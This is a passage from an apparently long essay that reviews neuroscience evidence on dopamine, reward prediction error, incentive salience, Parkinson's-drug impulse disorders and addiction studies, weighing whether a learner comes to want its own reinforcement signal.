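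In 1968, Wagner and colleagues published matching evidence from animals. On every trial the animals got a light together with one of two tones. In one condition, reinforcement always followed the light with the first tone and never followed the light with the second. In the other, it followed both combinations half the time. Reinforcement therefore followed the light on half of its appearances in both conditions. But when the light was tested alone, the animals whose tones had been reliable responded to it much less. Psychologists call this effect relative validity, meaning that the credit a cue gets depends on how well competing cues predict reinforcement, as well as on how well the cue itself does.

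With a single learning rate for all trials, the formula can't reproduce this result, because it gives the light a final value of one third in both conditions. The light ends up lower in the condition with reliable tones only if the learning rate is higher on rewarded trials than on unrewarded ones. *The fate of redundant cues* reproduced relative validity alongside another effect that no such adjustment can explain. Animals responded more to a blocked cue than to a cue that accompanied both a rewarded and an unrewarded partner. The formula predicts the opposite, with the blocked cue at zero and the other at one third. Either the blocked cue gains more credit than the formula predicts, or the unreliable cue loses more. Either would make it easier for a better predictor to take over.

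### Dopamine neurons when nothing is surprising

The formula described behaviour, and for two decades nobody knew what in the brain might carry the error. Schultz and colleagues linked recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys to temporal difference learning, a rule from computer science. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey touched a lever to get fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired the burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come.

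Temporal difference learning accounts for all three observations. It replaces the end of a trial with a running comparison between one moment and the next:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here V(t) is the value at one moment, V(t+1) is the value a moment later, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Suppose the woman turns a corner and unexpectedly sees her café's sign. The pudding is worth 10 and has always followed the sign, and γ is 1. The sign produces an error of 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. The pudding then produces an error of 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If the café has run out of pudding, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

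The errors over her whole outing add up to the reward minus what she expected at the start. If she had been expecting the pudding since breakfast, they add up to zero. A person who wanted to maximize this total would therefore look for good puddings while keeping her expectations low. Going to an unfamiliar café wouldn't reliably help. If its pudding is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 and she sensibly expects 5, the error is either +5 or −5, which averages to zero.

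Schultz and colleagues found each kind of response in only 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons they recorded. The neurons also responded briefly to novel stimuli unrelated to reward.

In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Wolfram Schultz tested whether dopamine neurons show blocking too. Monkeys learned that one picture predicted juice and another did not. The experimenters then added a new picture to each and gave juice after both pairs. The juice was a surprise only when the old picture in the pair had not predicted it. When the monkeys saw the new pictures alone, they licked in anticipation at the one that had come before surprising juice, and much less at the other, which was blocked. The dopamine neurons also responded to the first of these and hardly at all to the blocked one. This is better evidence than the light and the lever, because the two new pictures had come before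 juice equally often and differed only in whether the juice was a surprise.

### Undoing blocking with light

The recordings did not show whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, supplied the missing prediction error artificially. They used a virus to make rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and implanted an optical fibre so that a laser could make the neurons fire at a chosen moment. This technique, optogenetics, is much more selective than stimulation with an electrode.

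The rats spent about two weeks learning that a sound predicted sugar water. Then, for four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. Normally rats would learn little about the light, because the sound already predicted the sugar. But each time these rats received sugar, a laser made their dopamine neurons fire for a second, as if the sugar had been better than expected. The next day, the rats saw the flashing light alone and received no sugar. On the first trial they spent more time at the sugar port than either of two comparison groups. One group had no neurons that responded to the laser, and the other had received its laser pulses between trials. Over all three test trials, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

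Steinberg's team tested whether the extra dopamine had simply made the sugar seem nicer. They took two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally and paired the laser with one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, but they would poke their noses into a hole to receive the same laser pulses, so the pulses did reinforce behaviour.

Another experiment came close to giving rats the dopamine signal without the sugar. The team replaced the sugar with plain water, and later with nothing, while the laser continued to stimulate some rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar used to come. Ordinary rats soon lost interest. The stimulated rats kept going to the port when they heard the sound, though less than before, and a day after the test with no liquid they still did so with the laser off. The sound and the port had kept their value because the stimulation partly cancelled the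 negative prediction error that missing sugar usually causes. The result therefore doesn't show that the rats had stopped wanting sugar and started wanting dopamine.

The laser pulse could be acting as a reward or as an error, and these are hard to tell apart because an extra reward would also produce an error. Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, separated them by giving rats the pulse with the food from the start. If the pulse is part of the reward, the first cue should come to predict both food and pulse, and should then block learning about a second cue. If the pulse is an error, the rats can't cancel it by learning to expect it, and the second cue should still gain value. The rats learned about the second cue as well as about an unblocked one, while rats in three control groups showed normal blocking.

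This preprint claims to settle the matter, which is a strong claim for an experiment with 36 rats in four groups. It also acknowledges that the pulse may act more like a reward when the animal has to do something to get it, such as press a pedal. But if the result holds up, it explains why direct stimulation, unlike a meal, can teach a rat as much the tenth time as the first. David Redish had built this idea into a model of addiction in 2004.

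The dopamine burst at a cue also seems to be a prediction error, not the prediction that cancels a later error. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) silenced rats' dopamine neurons during a cue that already predicted food. If the burst carried the prediction, silencing it should have made the food surprising again, and the rats should have learned about a second cue presented with the first. Instead, the first cue still blocked learning about the second. But the silencing did stop the rats from learning about a new cue that came before the trained one, which requires an error at the trained cue.

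### Can a brain notice its own dopamine?

B had a great advantage in the arithmetic because it came before the reward on every rewarded trial. In ordinary conditioning, according to Schultz and colleagues, a cue must consistently come before the reward for the animal to form an association. The reward signal normally arrives with the reward, just when the learner updates its values. It is perfectly correlated with reward, as step 2 of the argument requires, but it comes too late to be a cue for the update it drives.

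Once an animal has learned which cues predict a reward, its dopamine neurons also fire at the earliest one, which may come a second or more before the reward. That burst is early enough to predict the reward itself. But if a monkey has learned that a light precedes juice, the light comes before the burst, and the size of the burst reflects a prediction the brain has already made. Even if the monkey could feel the burst, it would learn little about the juice that it hadn't learned from the light.

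A person can think about the reward signal before any reward comes, but that thought is a forecast and lacks the signal's perfect record. "This will set off my reward circuits" can be wrong, just as "this will be a good pudding" can. Most people also rarely have the thought when something rewards them. When they do, the sight and smell of the pudding usually predict the reward already, so little prediction error is left to reinforce the thought. It would be reinforced much more if it regularly accompanied rewards that were better than the person otherwise expected.

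The remaining possibility is that a brain can sense its own dopamine more or less directly. This is trivially true in that any neuron with dopamine receptors responds to the chemical, but that doesn't show that an animal can use the response as it uses a light or a sound. Dudman's *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* describes an experiment that stimulated dopamine neurons either at the time of reward or in place of a cue. Stimulation at the time of reward was enough to make the animals seek the reward and keep seeking it. When stimulation replaced the cue, the animals did not use it as information that a reward was coming.

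Steinberg and colleagues had a related worry, that their rats might have learned separately about the sugar and the laser pulse. They thought this unlikely, partly because dopamine neurons do not distinguish between kinds of reward, so it isn't obvious how a rat could tell the pulse from the sugar. The rats' indifference between the two flavours also suggests that they did not learn about them separately.

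All this evidence comes from brief dopamine activity in rodents and monkeys. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* puts the natural response at one or two tenths of a second. A larger and slower change in dopamine might have effects that a person can notice, such as excitement or alertness, and those effects could themselves become cues. So the failure of a short pulse to work as a cue is evidence about the signal in ordinary learning, but much weaker evidence about an intense artificial one.

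Even a signal that the learner could sense in advance might not take all the value from a world target. In the example with A and B, both cues appeared together. Suppose instead that the woman sees the pudding first and, on 90 percent of occasions, feels a moment later that her reward circuits are about to respond. Reward always follows this feeling. Temporal difference learning gives the feeling a value of 1 and the sight of the pudding a value of 0.9, because the pudding predicts the feeling well. She would want both, which fits a weak reward drive better than a strong one. We can't tell from these values whether she would still want the pudding for its own sake or only as a means to the feeling.

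### Does dopamine track reinforcement best?

Many neuroscientists now doubt that dopamine is a single signal carrying a single quantity, reward prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new paradigm that will either improve the classical theory considerably or abandon it. The pattern Schultz and colleagues described is clearest in dopamine neurons that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and neighbouring areas, and those that run elsewhere often behave differently. Even in the accumbens, dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The simplest version of the theory rules this out, but a small change to how value grows near the goal can accommodate it.

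The most direct challenge came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that when an animal gets a reward, it looks back to work out what tends to come before rewards of that kind, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received sugar water at random times with no cue. Their dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience, whereas a reward prediction error should have stayed level, or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

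Looking back gives different answers from looking ahead. Suppose a cue comes before every reward but only 10 percent of its appearances lead to one. Looking ahead, the cue is a poor predictor, and looking back, it has a perfect record. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, assume that animals store the backward record and compute the forward prediction from it with Bayes' rule:

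P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

For cues A and B above, with rewards on 90 percent of trials, this formula gives 0.9 for A (1 × 0.9 / 1) and 1 for B (1 × 0.9 / 0.9). On this formula alone, A keeps nearly all its value, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule eventually takes it to zero. The full model has further parts that could change the result, but how completely a perfect predictor displaces a good one depends on which theory of learning is right.

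Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues tested the theory on mice that had learned to expect sugar half the time after each of two tones. They then stopped giving sugar after the first tone. Some mice now heard only that tone, while others also heard the second, which still led to sugar half the time. Both groups stopped licking in response to the first tone. When sugar followed it again, the first group relearned within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had originally, and 40 percent of those mice never relearned. The researchers conclude that giving sugar without the first tone had erased the old memory, while withholding sugar after the tone had only suppressed the behaviour. A third group heard the rewarded second tone only in later sessions, more than two days after it had stopped responding to the first, and was also slow to relearn. This is hard to explain if an animal decides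 whether to keep the memory while the first tone is going unrewarded.

The erasure required dopamine. When the team suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each sugar reward, the mice kept the old memory and relearned quickly. So the two theories disagree about which quantity dopamine signals, but both give dopamine at the time of reward a controlling role in learning. The 2026 paper is a preprint from the group that devised the retrospective theory, so an independent replication would be valuable.

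Dopamine also responds to surprises unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats learning which neutral cue followed which. Its release tracked errors in those predictions as well as errors about reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which artificial bursts of dopamine did not give the preceding cues any value of their own. The rats instead learned what followed the cues. On this reading, the rats that Steinberg's team stimulated may have learned that the flashing light meant sugar without coming to value the light itself. This also makes ordinary learning less likely to produce a general desire for dopamine, since a burst could strengthen a belief about the world without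 making anything more desirable.

The clearest exception to reward prediction error comes from Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Their mice heard a cloud of mostly high or mostly low tones and chose a left or right port to get a reward. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, further back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the opposite side, and it did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. This response shrank as the mouse came to choose the same side consistently for each sound, and grew again when the experimenters switched to an unfamiliar sound.

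The researchers call this an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation. It reinforces whatever the animal just did, good or bad. When the researchers used a laser to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. Mice without these dopamine neurons learned more slowly and never became as accurate.

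Repetition alone can't solve the task, because a mouse that starts by choosing at random would only learn to keep choosing at random. In the team's computer model, reward prediction errors first make the correct choices more common, and action prediction errors then turn them into stable habits. Experiments fit this account. Switching off cells in the tail made no significant difference early in training and consistently affected choices only once the mice were correct more than about 65 percent of the time.

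Step 2 of the argument therefore needs qualifying. Dopamine still tracks reinforcement more closely than food or friendship does, but no single dopamine signal tracks all of it. Reward prediction error tracks one part of learning and action prediction error tracks another, so a brain that came to want its own reinforcement signal would have at least two possible targets.

One of these signals, dopamine in the tail of the striatum, changes what a mouse does next time as directly as any reward signal could, but it doesn't seem to attract the mice at all. They neither sought nor avoided a place where the laser released it. When they could choose freely between ports, they showed no preference for the port that delivered it. They did prefer a port that delivered dopamine in the ventral striatum, so the test could detect a preference.

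## From 1982: dopamine, wanting and the effects of medication

The mice that preferred the port with dopamine in the ventral striatum may have enjoyed it. In 1982 the psychologist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine carries the pleasure of food, drugs and other rewards. On this view, an animal on a dopamine-blocking drug stops working for food because the food no longer gives it pleasure. If Wise was right, felt pleasure and dopamine are nearly the same signal, and anyone who seeks pleasure is in effect seeking dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that this was the dominant theory at the time, and that they believed it too until their own experiments with rats contradicted it.

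### Sugar on the tongue

Berridge measured liking by the same kind of facial reactions that he and Valenstein recorded in their stimulated rats. Experimenters drip a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube and film its reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes a recent version, in which a rat is filmed from below as it receives one millilitre of weak sugar solution over a minute. Researchers count how often it licks its paws and moves its tongue, including the sideways movements that very good tastes produce.

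The rat gets the sugar without any effort, so even an animal that never seeks food can take the test. Berridge, Robinson and colleagues destroyed rats' dopamine projections with a toxin, and some rats lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they reacted normally to sugar in the mouth. After training that gave them an aversion to the taste, they gaped at it instead, which showed that their reactions were not fixed reflexes and that they could still learn something about a reward with almost no dopamine. A drug that improves taste without acting on dopamine also increased their reactions to another sweet solution.

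Studies of rats licking from a spout provide some conflicting evidence. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that drugs which block one family of dopamine receptors shorten each burst of licking, just as diluting the sugar does, which suggests that the rats enjoy the sugar less. But *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out that a rat has to approach the spout and choose to drink, so the measure reflects both how much the rat wants the sugar and how much it likes it. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the case in rats heavily dependent on one kind of measurement.

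Evidence from people makes the pleasure theory harder to defend. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which Parkinson's patients with depleted dopamine gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about rewards. In other studies, suppressing people's dopamine reduced how much they said they wanted a reward, but not how much they said they liked it.

Robinson and Berridge replaced the pleasure theory with incentive salience, the pull that the sight, sound or thought of a reward exerts at a particular moment. They propose that dopamine gives this pull to things that would otherwise be neutral, such as a café's sign. This pull differs from a considered judgement that the café's pudding will be good, so hunger, stress or excitement can make the sign harder to walk past without changing a person's opinion of the pudding.

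### More dopamine, more pull

If dopamine mainly produces incentive salience, raising it strengthens the pull of whatever cue is present, even if the animal doesn't want dopamine or have any idea of it. With extra dopamine, the woman might want pudding more when she is outside a café and want to gamble more when she is outside a casino.

Experiments on rats show that what a rat pursues can depend on what is present when its dopamine pathway is activated. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that received stimulation of the amygdala, which recruits this pathway, together with either sugar or cocaine. The rats whose stimulation came with sugar pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine, and the others did the reverse. In another version, the stimulation came when the rats touched a rod that gave them mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept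 returning to it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that an animal can want something it doesn't like at all. But the rats also received the stimulation at the rod, so they may have been climbing the barrier for the stimulation. They also sought out cues associated with the shocks, which favours Robinson and Berridge's interpretation but doesn't rule out the other, since those cues could have come to predict the stimulation too.

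Incentive salience is also a problem for step 3 of the argument, that training favours whatever fits reinforcement best. In experiments that Robinson and Berridge review, rats were more attracted to a cue that predicted a reward half the time than to one that always did. The finding concerns rats' approach to cues and not their long-term goals, but it shows that a cue that fits reinforcement better can be less attractive.

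Some researchers don't accept that dopamine changes what an animal wants. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments in which changing rats' dopamine didn't alter their preferences among free foods, but increasing it made them work harder for a food they already preferred. On either account, extra dopamine makes the animal pursue food.

### Gambling on a Parkinson's drug

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors make up for the missing dopamine in two main ways. They give levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Case reports had linked the agonists to impulse control disorders, in which a person can't resist doing something harmful, such as gambling away their savings.

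In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers chose at random from patients with scheduled visits at specialist centres and interviewed them about four behaviours. A drug manufacturer supported the study. The researchers found compulsive buying in 5.7 percent of patients, problem gambling in 5.0 percent, binge eating in 4.3 percent and compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5 percent. At least one of these disorders affected 17.1 percent of the patients on a dopamine agonist and 6.9 percent of the rest. Among patients who took levodopa alone, the rate was about 7 percent.

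Ten years later Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found nearly the same gap in 470 patients in Luxembourg. Impulse control disorders affected 15.4 percent of patients on agonists and 6.9 percent of those not on them. Age may explain part of the difference in both comparisons, because younger patients are more prone to these disorders and doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients.

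Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control*, describe a French cohort of 412 patients whom specialists interviewed every year for up to six years. Of these patients, 47.6 percent had an impulse control disorder at some point. The odds of having one were 2.7 times as high in patients who had taken an agonist in the past year, and they rose with both the average dose and the length of treatment. Patients who cut their dose by more than half still had high rates of these disorders, but the rate in those who stopped no longer differed significantly from the rate in patients who had never taken an agonist. Levodopa use was not significantly associated with the disorders. Since 87 percent of the cohort took an agonist at some point, the comparison group of non-users had only about 54 people.

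The figure of almost half probably includes some mild cases. According to *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients*, 17.5 percent of one group of untreated patients screened positive for such a disorder, about the same as healthy people, though none met the full diagnostic criteria. But patients also hide these behaviours. In *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) mention a Swiss study in which relatives reported hypersexuality in 55 percent of patients, but only 17 percent of patients reported it themselves. Their review covers 349 studies, including a French one with as many as 12,000 patients, and most of its prevalence estimates lie between 15 and 35 percent.

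The effect also appears in people without Parkinson's disease. Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists for benign tumours of the pituitary gland, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients* pools observational studies of this use, covering 1,247 people. The odds of an impulse control disorder were 2.4 times as high with the drugs as without them. The increase was clear for hypersexuality but uncertain for gambling.

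These patients pursue things in the world harder than before. A man on pramipexole who spends his evenings at a slot machine wants to win. Few such patients take their Parkinson's drugs compulsively, and many don't suspect that the tablets are connected to their gambling. If extra stimulation of dopamine receptors automatically made people want more of it, we would expect many of these patients to seek out the tablets.

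### Patients who take too much

A minority do seek the medication. Patients with dopamine dysregulation syndrome take more of their Parkinson's drugs than they need for movement and resist attempts to lower the dose. They often continue even though the excess causes severe involuntary movements. Some hoard tablets, and Robinson and Berridge mention patients who visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. This takes planning, so it is more than a reflex reinforced by the last dose.

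Estimates of how common the syndrome is depend on which patients researchers study. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* cites 15 cases among 364 patients at a British clinic and 7 among 202 at an Italian one, or between 3 and 4 percent. It calls such figures underestimates because patients are embarrassed, but they also come from specialist centres, whose patients aren't a typical sample. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* gives a range of 2.2 to 10.4 percent. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 9.4 percent of patients reported compulsive use of their medication, which is a looser standard than a clinical diagnosis.

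Men and people who develop Parkinson's early are at higher risk of overusing their medication. Patients who already have symptoms such as hypersexuality or compulsive shopping are also at higher risk, so the same person can both pursue things in the world more intensely and overuse the drug.

These patients' goal is less clear. Levodopa wears off between doses, and the resulting "off" periods can bring anxiety and low mood as well as stiffness. *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* reports that patients justify their extra doses as a way to avoid these feelings. They may be using the drug for an ordinary purpose, like the man with narcolepsy who pressed a button to stay awake.

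Relief can't be the whole explanation, because some patients' craving continues or even intensifies just after a dose, according to Robinson and Berridge. They add that these patients don't necessarily like the medication more than other patients do. In brain scans, the amount of dopamine that levodopa released in such patients correlated with how much they wanted the drug, not how much they liked it. This suggests that the tablet has acquired incentive salience. Pursuing a drug that acts directly on the dopamine system is closer to wireheading than gambling is, but the patients may want the tablet much as Olds's rats wanted the pedal.

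### Why some patients turn to the drug

The speed of the drug is one likely cause. Doctors see the syndrome mostly with levodopa, especially the fast-acting forms that *Impact of Impulse Control Disorders on Sleep-Wake Regulation in Parkinson's Disease* describes, and with injections of apomorphine, a short-acting agonist. The agonists pramipexole and ropinirole carry the highest risk of impulse control disorders but act more slowly. Because apomorphine is also an agonist, the difference can't simply be between levodopa and agonists. A fast drug changes how patients feel soon after they take it, so they can easily credit the drug. A slower drug acts over hours of ordinary life, so they may instead credit whatever is in front of them, such as a slot machine or a shop window.

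Self-dosing gives patients the opportunity to overuse their medication, but it can't be enough by itself to cause overuse, since nearly all Parkinson's patients take their own tablets at home. Continuous delivery removes much of the opportunity. Wolfschlag and colleagues report that a levodopa gel pumped into the intestine reduces impulsive behaviours, and that apomorphine infusions do so to some degree. This is only indirect evidence about overuse, because the results concern impulsive behaviours in general and doctors often change a patient's other drugs when they start a pump. Findings conflict on whether extended-release agonists lower the risk at all.

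The patient also has to connect the drug with its effect. Someone on levodopa can learn this several times a day, because an "off" period ends soon after a dose, but the gambler gets no such prompt feedback. In one group of patients, the median delay between starting an agonist and developing an impulse control disorder was 23 months. Wolfschlag and colleagues found that most relatives receive no warning about the risk.

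When doctors stop an agonist because of an impulse control disorder, some patients become anxious and depressed and crave the drug. According to the review of sleep and impulse control, dopamine dysregulation syndrome can then appear for the first time, as patients take other medication to feel better. This fits the idea that people start to seek the drug once they have learned what it does for them, since withdrawal can make its effect obvious. But withdrawal also makes them feel worse, which could be enough on its own to make them seek the drug.

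None of these studies randomly assigned patients to fast or slow drugs, or to knowing or not knowing about the link. Biology could also matter more than learning. Robinson and Berridge cite scans in which levodopa released unusually large amounts of dopamine in patients with either condition when they saw images related to their addiction. So a more reactive dopamine system may make both conditions more likely, and what patients learn may influence which one they develop.

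### A tablet is not a prediction error

A natural burst of dopamine lasts a fraction of a second and follows a particular surprise. Levodopa raises dopamine across much of the brain for hours, and an agonist stimulates receptors whether or not dopamine neurons are firing. *The effects of pramipexole on motivational vigour during a saccade task* summarises a theory that the slow background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward and makes animals respond faster, while the brief bursts signal prediction errors. If this is right, medication mostly tests the effect of raising the background level. It can't show whether a person would come to want brief bursts that followed their own actions.

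Medication may also contribute to the gambling by distorting learning. Untreated Parkinson's patients learn well from punishment and poorly from reward, and agonists reverse this pattern. This may be because an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors when dopamine neurons pause after a disappointment, so the patient learns less from losses.

Suppose a slot machine gives a net win of 8 on one play in ten and a net loss of 1 on the other nine. It loses 0.1 per play on average, and someone who learns equally from good and bad surprises will eventually value it at −0.1. If bad surprises change the value only half as much as good ones, it settles where the two balance:

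0.1 × (8 − V) = 0.5 × 0.9 × (V + 1)

This gives V ≈ 0.64, so a losing machine now seems worth playing. The patient may therefore gamble because the drug has strengthened his urge to play, raised his estimate of what the machine will pay, or both. In each case he values the machine, and the calculation includes no desire for dopamine.

The patients' age also limits the comparison. The French cohort had an average age of 62, so its members had decades to become attached to food, sex, money and their families before they took a dopamine drug. Their behaviour is good evidence about what extra dopamine does to a person with established desires, but much weaker evidence about which desires a learner would form with high dopamine from the start.

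## From the 1970s: drug use and direct stimulation of dopamine neurons

Parkinson's patients mostly take dopamine drugs late in life and on medical advice, whereas people who smoke, drink or use cocaine usually start much younger and by choice. According to *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs*, all addictive drugs raise dopamine in the areas that the reward pathway supplies, though by different chemical routes. A first dose therefore exposes people unusually directly to their own reward signal, and researchers can count how many go on to pursue more of it.

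Drugs are an imperfect test because they affect more than dopamine. Cocaine, for example, also raises serotonin and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry messages between neurons. Stimulating dopamine neurons with a laser isolates the effect of dopamine much better, but those experiments use mice and rats.

### Heroin in Vietnam and at home

In 1971 heroin was cheap, pure and easy to find in Vietnam, and American officials feared that thousands of soldiers would come home addicted. That year the sociologist Lee Robins surveyed service members and veterans. She found that 45 percent had used opium or heroin in Vietnam (*Beyond America's War on Drugs*), and about a fifth said they had been addicted there. Her best-known result is that only 5 percent of the addicted men were still addicted in their first year at home (*Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*).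 Robins and her colleagues later reported that about half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam tried heroin again after their return, but only about one in eight became addicted again within three years.

So people can become addicted to a drug and then mostly go back to other things. The survey doesn't show which change in the men's lives was responsible. At home, heroin was expensive and hard to find, their families and jobs were nearby, and the barracks where they had smoked it were thousands of miles away. The army also tested their urine before the flight home, which gave them a good reason to stop.

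Patients at the federal hospital for addiction in Lexington, Kentucky, did much worse. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* cites figures from 1943, when only 13 percent of voluntary patients were abstinent six months after discharge. Part of the gap arises because Lexington's figure measures abstinence and Robins's measures addiction, so a veteran who used heroin twice without becoming addicted would count as a failure only by Lexington's standard. The groups also differed, in that many soldiers used heroin because it was available, whereas people usually went to Lexington after they had failed to stop on their own or a court had sent them. *Military veterans with mental health problems* adds that veterans who continued to use opiates tended to have used drugs and engaged in deviant activities before they enlisted.

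Even at Lexington, drug use responded to consequences. Of the patients who had to attend as a condition of probation, 27 percent were abstinent after six months, as were 31 percent of those on parole. These patients risked prison if they relapsed, though they may also have done better than voluntary patients because most voluntary patients left before treatment ended. Money can also help. Stephen Higgins and his colleagues paid people addicted to cocaine to stay off the drug and taught them about its effects. These people stayed abstinent longer than people in twelve-step treatment, though we can't credit the money alone because they also got the lessons. Still, if a modest payment can keep someone off cocaine, that person doesn't want cocaine above everything else.

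Dependence is still serious. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* follows a group of Australians with heroin dependence. At the start, 98.7 percent had used heroin in the past month, compared with 24.4 percent after 18 to 20 years. That share fell over the first 11 years and then stopped falling. The later figure leaves out people who had died or whom the researchers could no longer find, so it probably makes the outcome look better than it was.

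### How many users become dependent

Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large survey of American adults to estimate, in 2011, the share of users who become dependent at some point in their lives:

| Drug | Users who become dependent |
|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 8.9% |

Other estimates for cannabis are higher. *Challenging the “Inoffensiveness” of Regular Cannabis Use* gives about one user in six or seven for Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and Janni Leung and colleagues estimated 13 percent in a 2020 meta-analysis. Surveys miss many people who are homeless, in prison or dead, so the true shares for cocaine and alcohol may also be higher.

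The ranking doesn't follow the intensity of the experience. Few people describe their first cigarette as euphoric, yet nicotine users become dependent about three times as often as cocaine users. Repetition probably explains part of this. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs of each gets 200 small doses, each within seconds of a puff. For most of the last century, smokers could do this even at work and at dinner. Cocaine is harder to use that often because it is illegal and costs much more.

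Dependence also falls well short of a strong reward drive. A dependent smoker will stand outside in the rain to smoke a cigarette, but usually goes back to the party afterward.

### Rats with something else to do

In a standard experiment, a rat can press a lever for a drug but has little else to do. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada suspected that this was why laboratory rats took so much morphine. They built Rat Park, a large enclosure where males and females lived together with places to climb and hide. They offered plain water and a sweetened morphine solution to the rats in the park and to rats living alone in small cages. The caged rats drank much more of the morphine.

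The result is better known than its replications justify. In 1996 Bruce Petrie tried to reproduce it and found no comparable effect of housing. He suspected that the breeder's rats had changed genetically since the original experiment. There is better evidence for the broader idea that social conditions affect drug-taking. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, a review, concludes that isolation and social stress generally increase rats' later intake of cocaine, heroin, alcohol and amphetamine, and that rewarding company can reduce drug-taking even in rats that have taken drugs for a long time.

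Letting rats choose between a drug and another reward tests their preference more directly than comparing rats kept in different cages. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues gave rats two levers. One delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Every day the rats sampled each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They had free access to ordinary food and water in their home cages. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the sweet water. The rats took about three doses of cocaine a day, while rats offered only cocaine take about thirty in the same amount of time.

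The rats' preference for sweet water does not seem to be explained by too small a dose of cocaine or too little experience of it. When Lenoir and colleagues raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, the rats still chose the sweet water. Eleven rats took cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, more than tripling their daily intake, and afterwards none of them preferred it to the sweet water.

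Delay is a more serious objection. Cocaine took about six seconds to have a visible effect, while the sweet water arrived in less than two. When the researchers delayed the water by up to 18 seconds, its advantage shrank only a little. But in 2021 Serge Ahmed, the senior researcher on the original study, and his colleagues reported that rats shifted towards cocaine when both rewards came after the same added delay. This makes sense if animals judge delays in proportion, because a difference of a few seconds then matters less when both rewards take a long time to arrive. So the rats preferred sweet water partly because it came sooner.

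In earlier experiments, by contrast, most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to food, even when they lost a dangerous amount of weight. Lenoir and colleagues reply that the food was usually unsweetened and that in some experiments it took ten times as much effort to get as the cocaine. But they also cite one experiment on equal terms in which every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. They can't rule out that primates are more susceptible to cocaine than rodents, which would matter here because people are primates.

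Rats will also switch to cocaine if sweet water takes enough extra work to get. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, researchers required up to 16 times as many lever presses for sweet water as for cocaine, to find the ratio at which rats chose the two equally often. *Sugar addiction*, a review, concludes from other kinds of test that rats' motivation for sugar is less robust than their motivation for cocaine or heroin. The 94 percent figure therefore applies to one set of lever-press requirements and delays.

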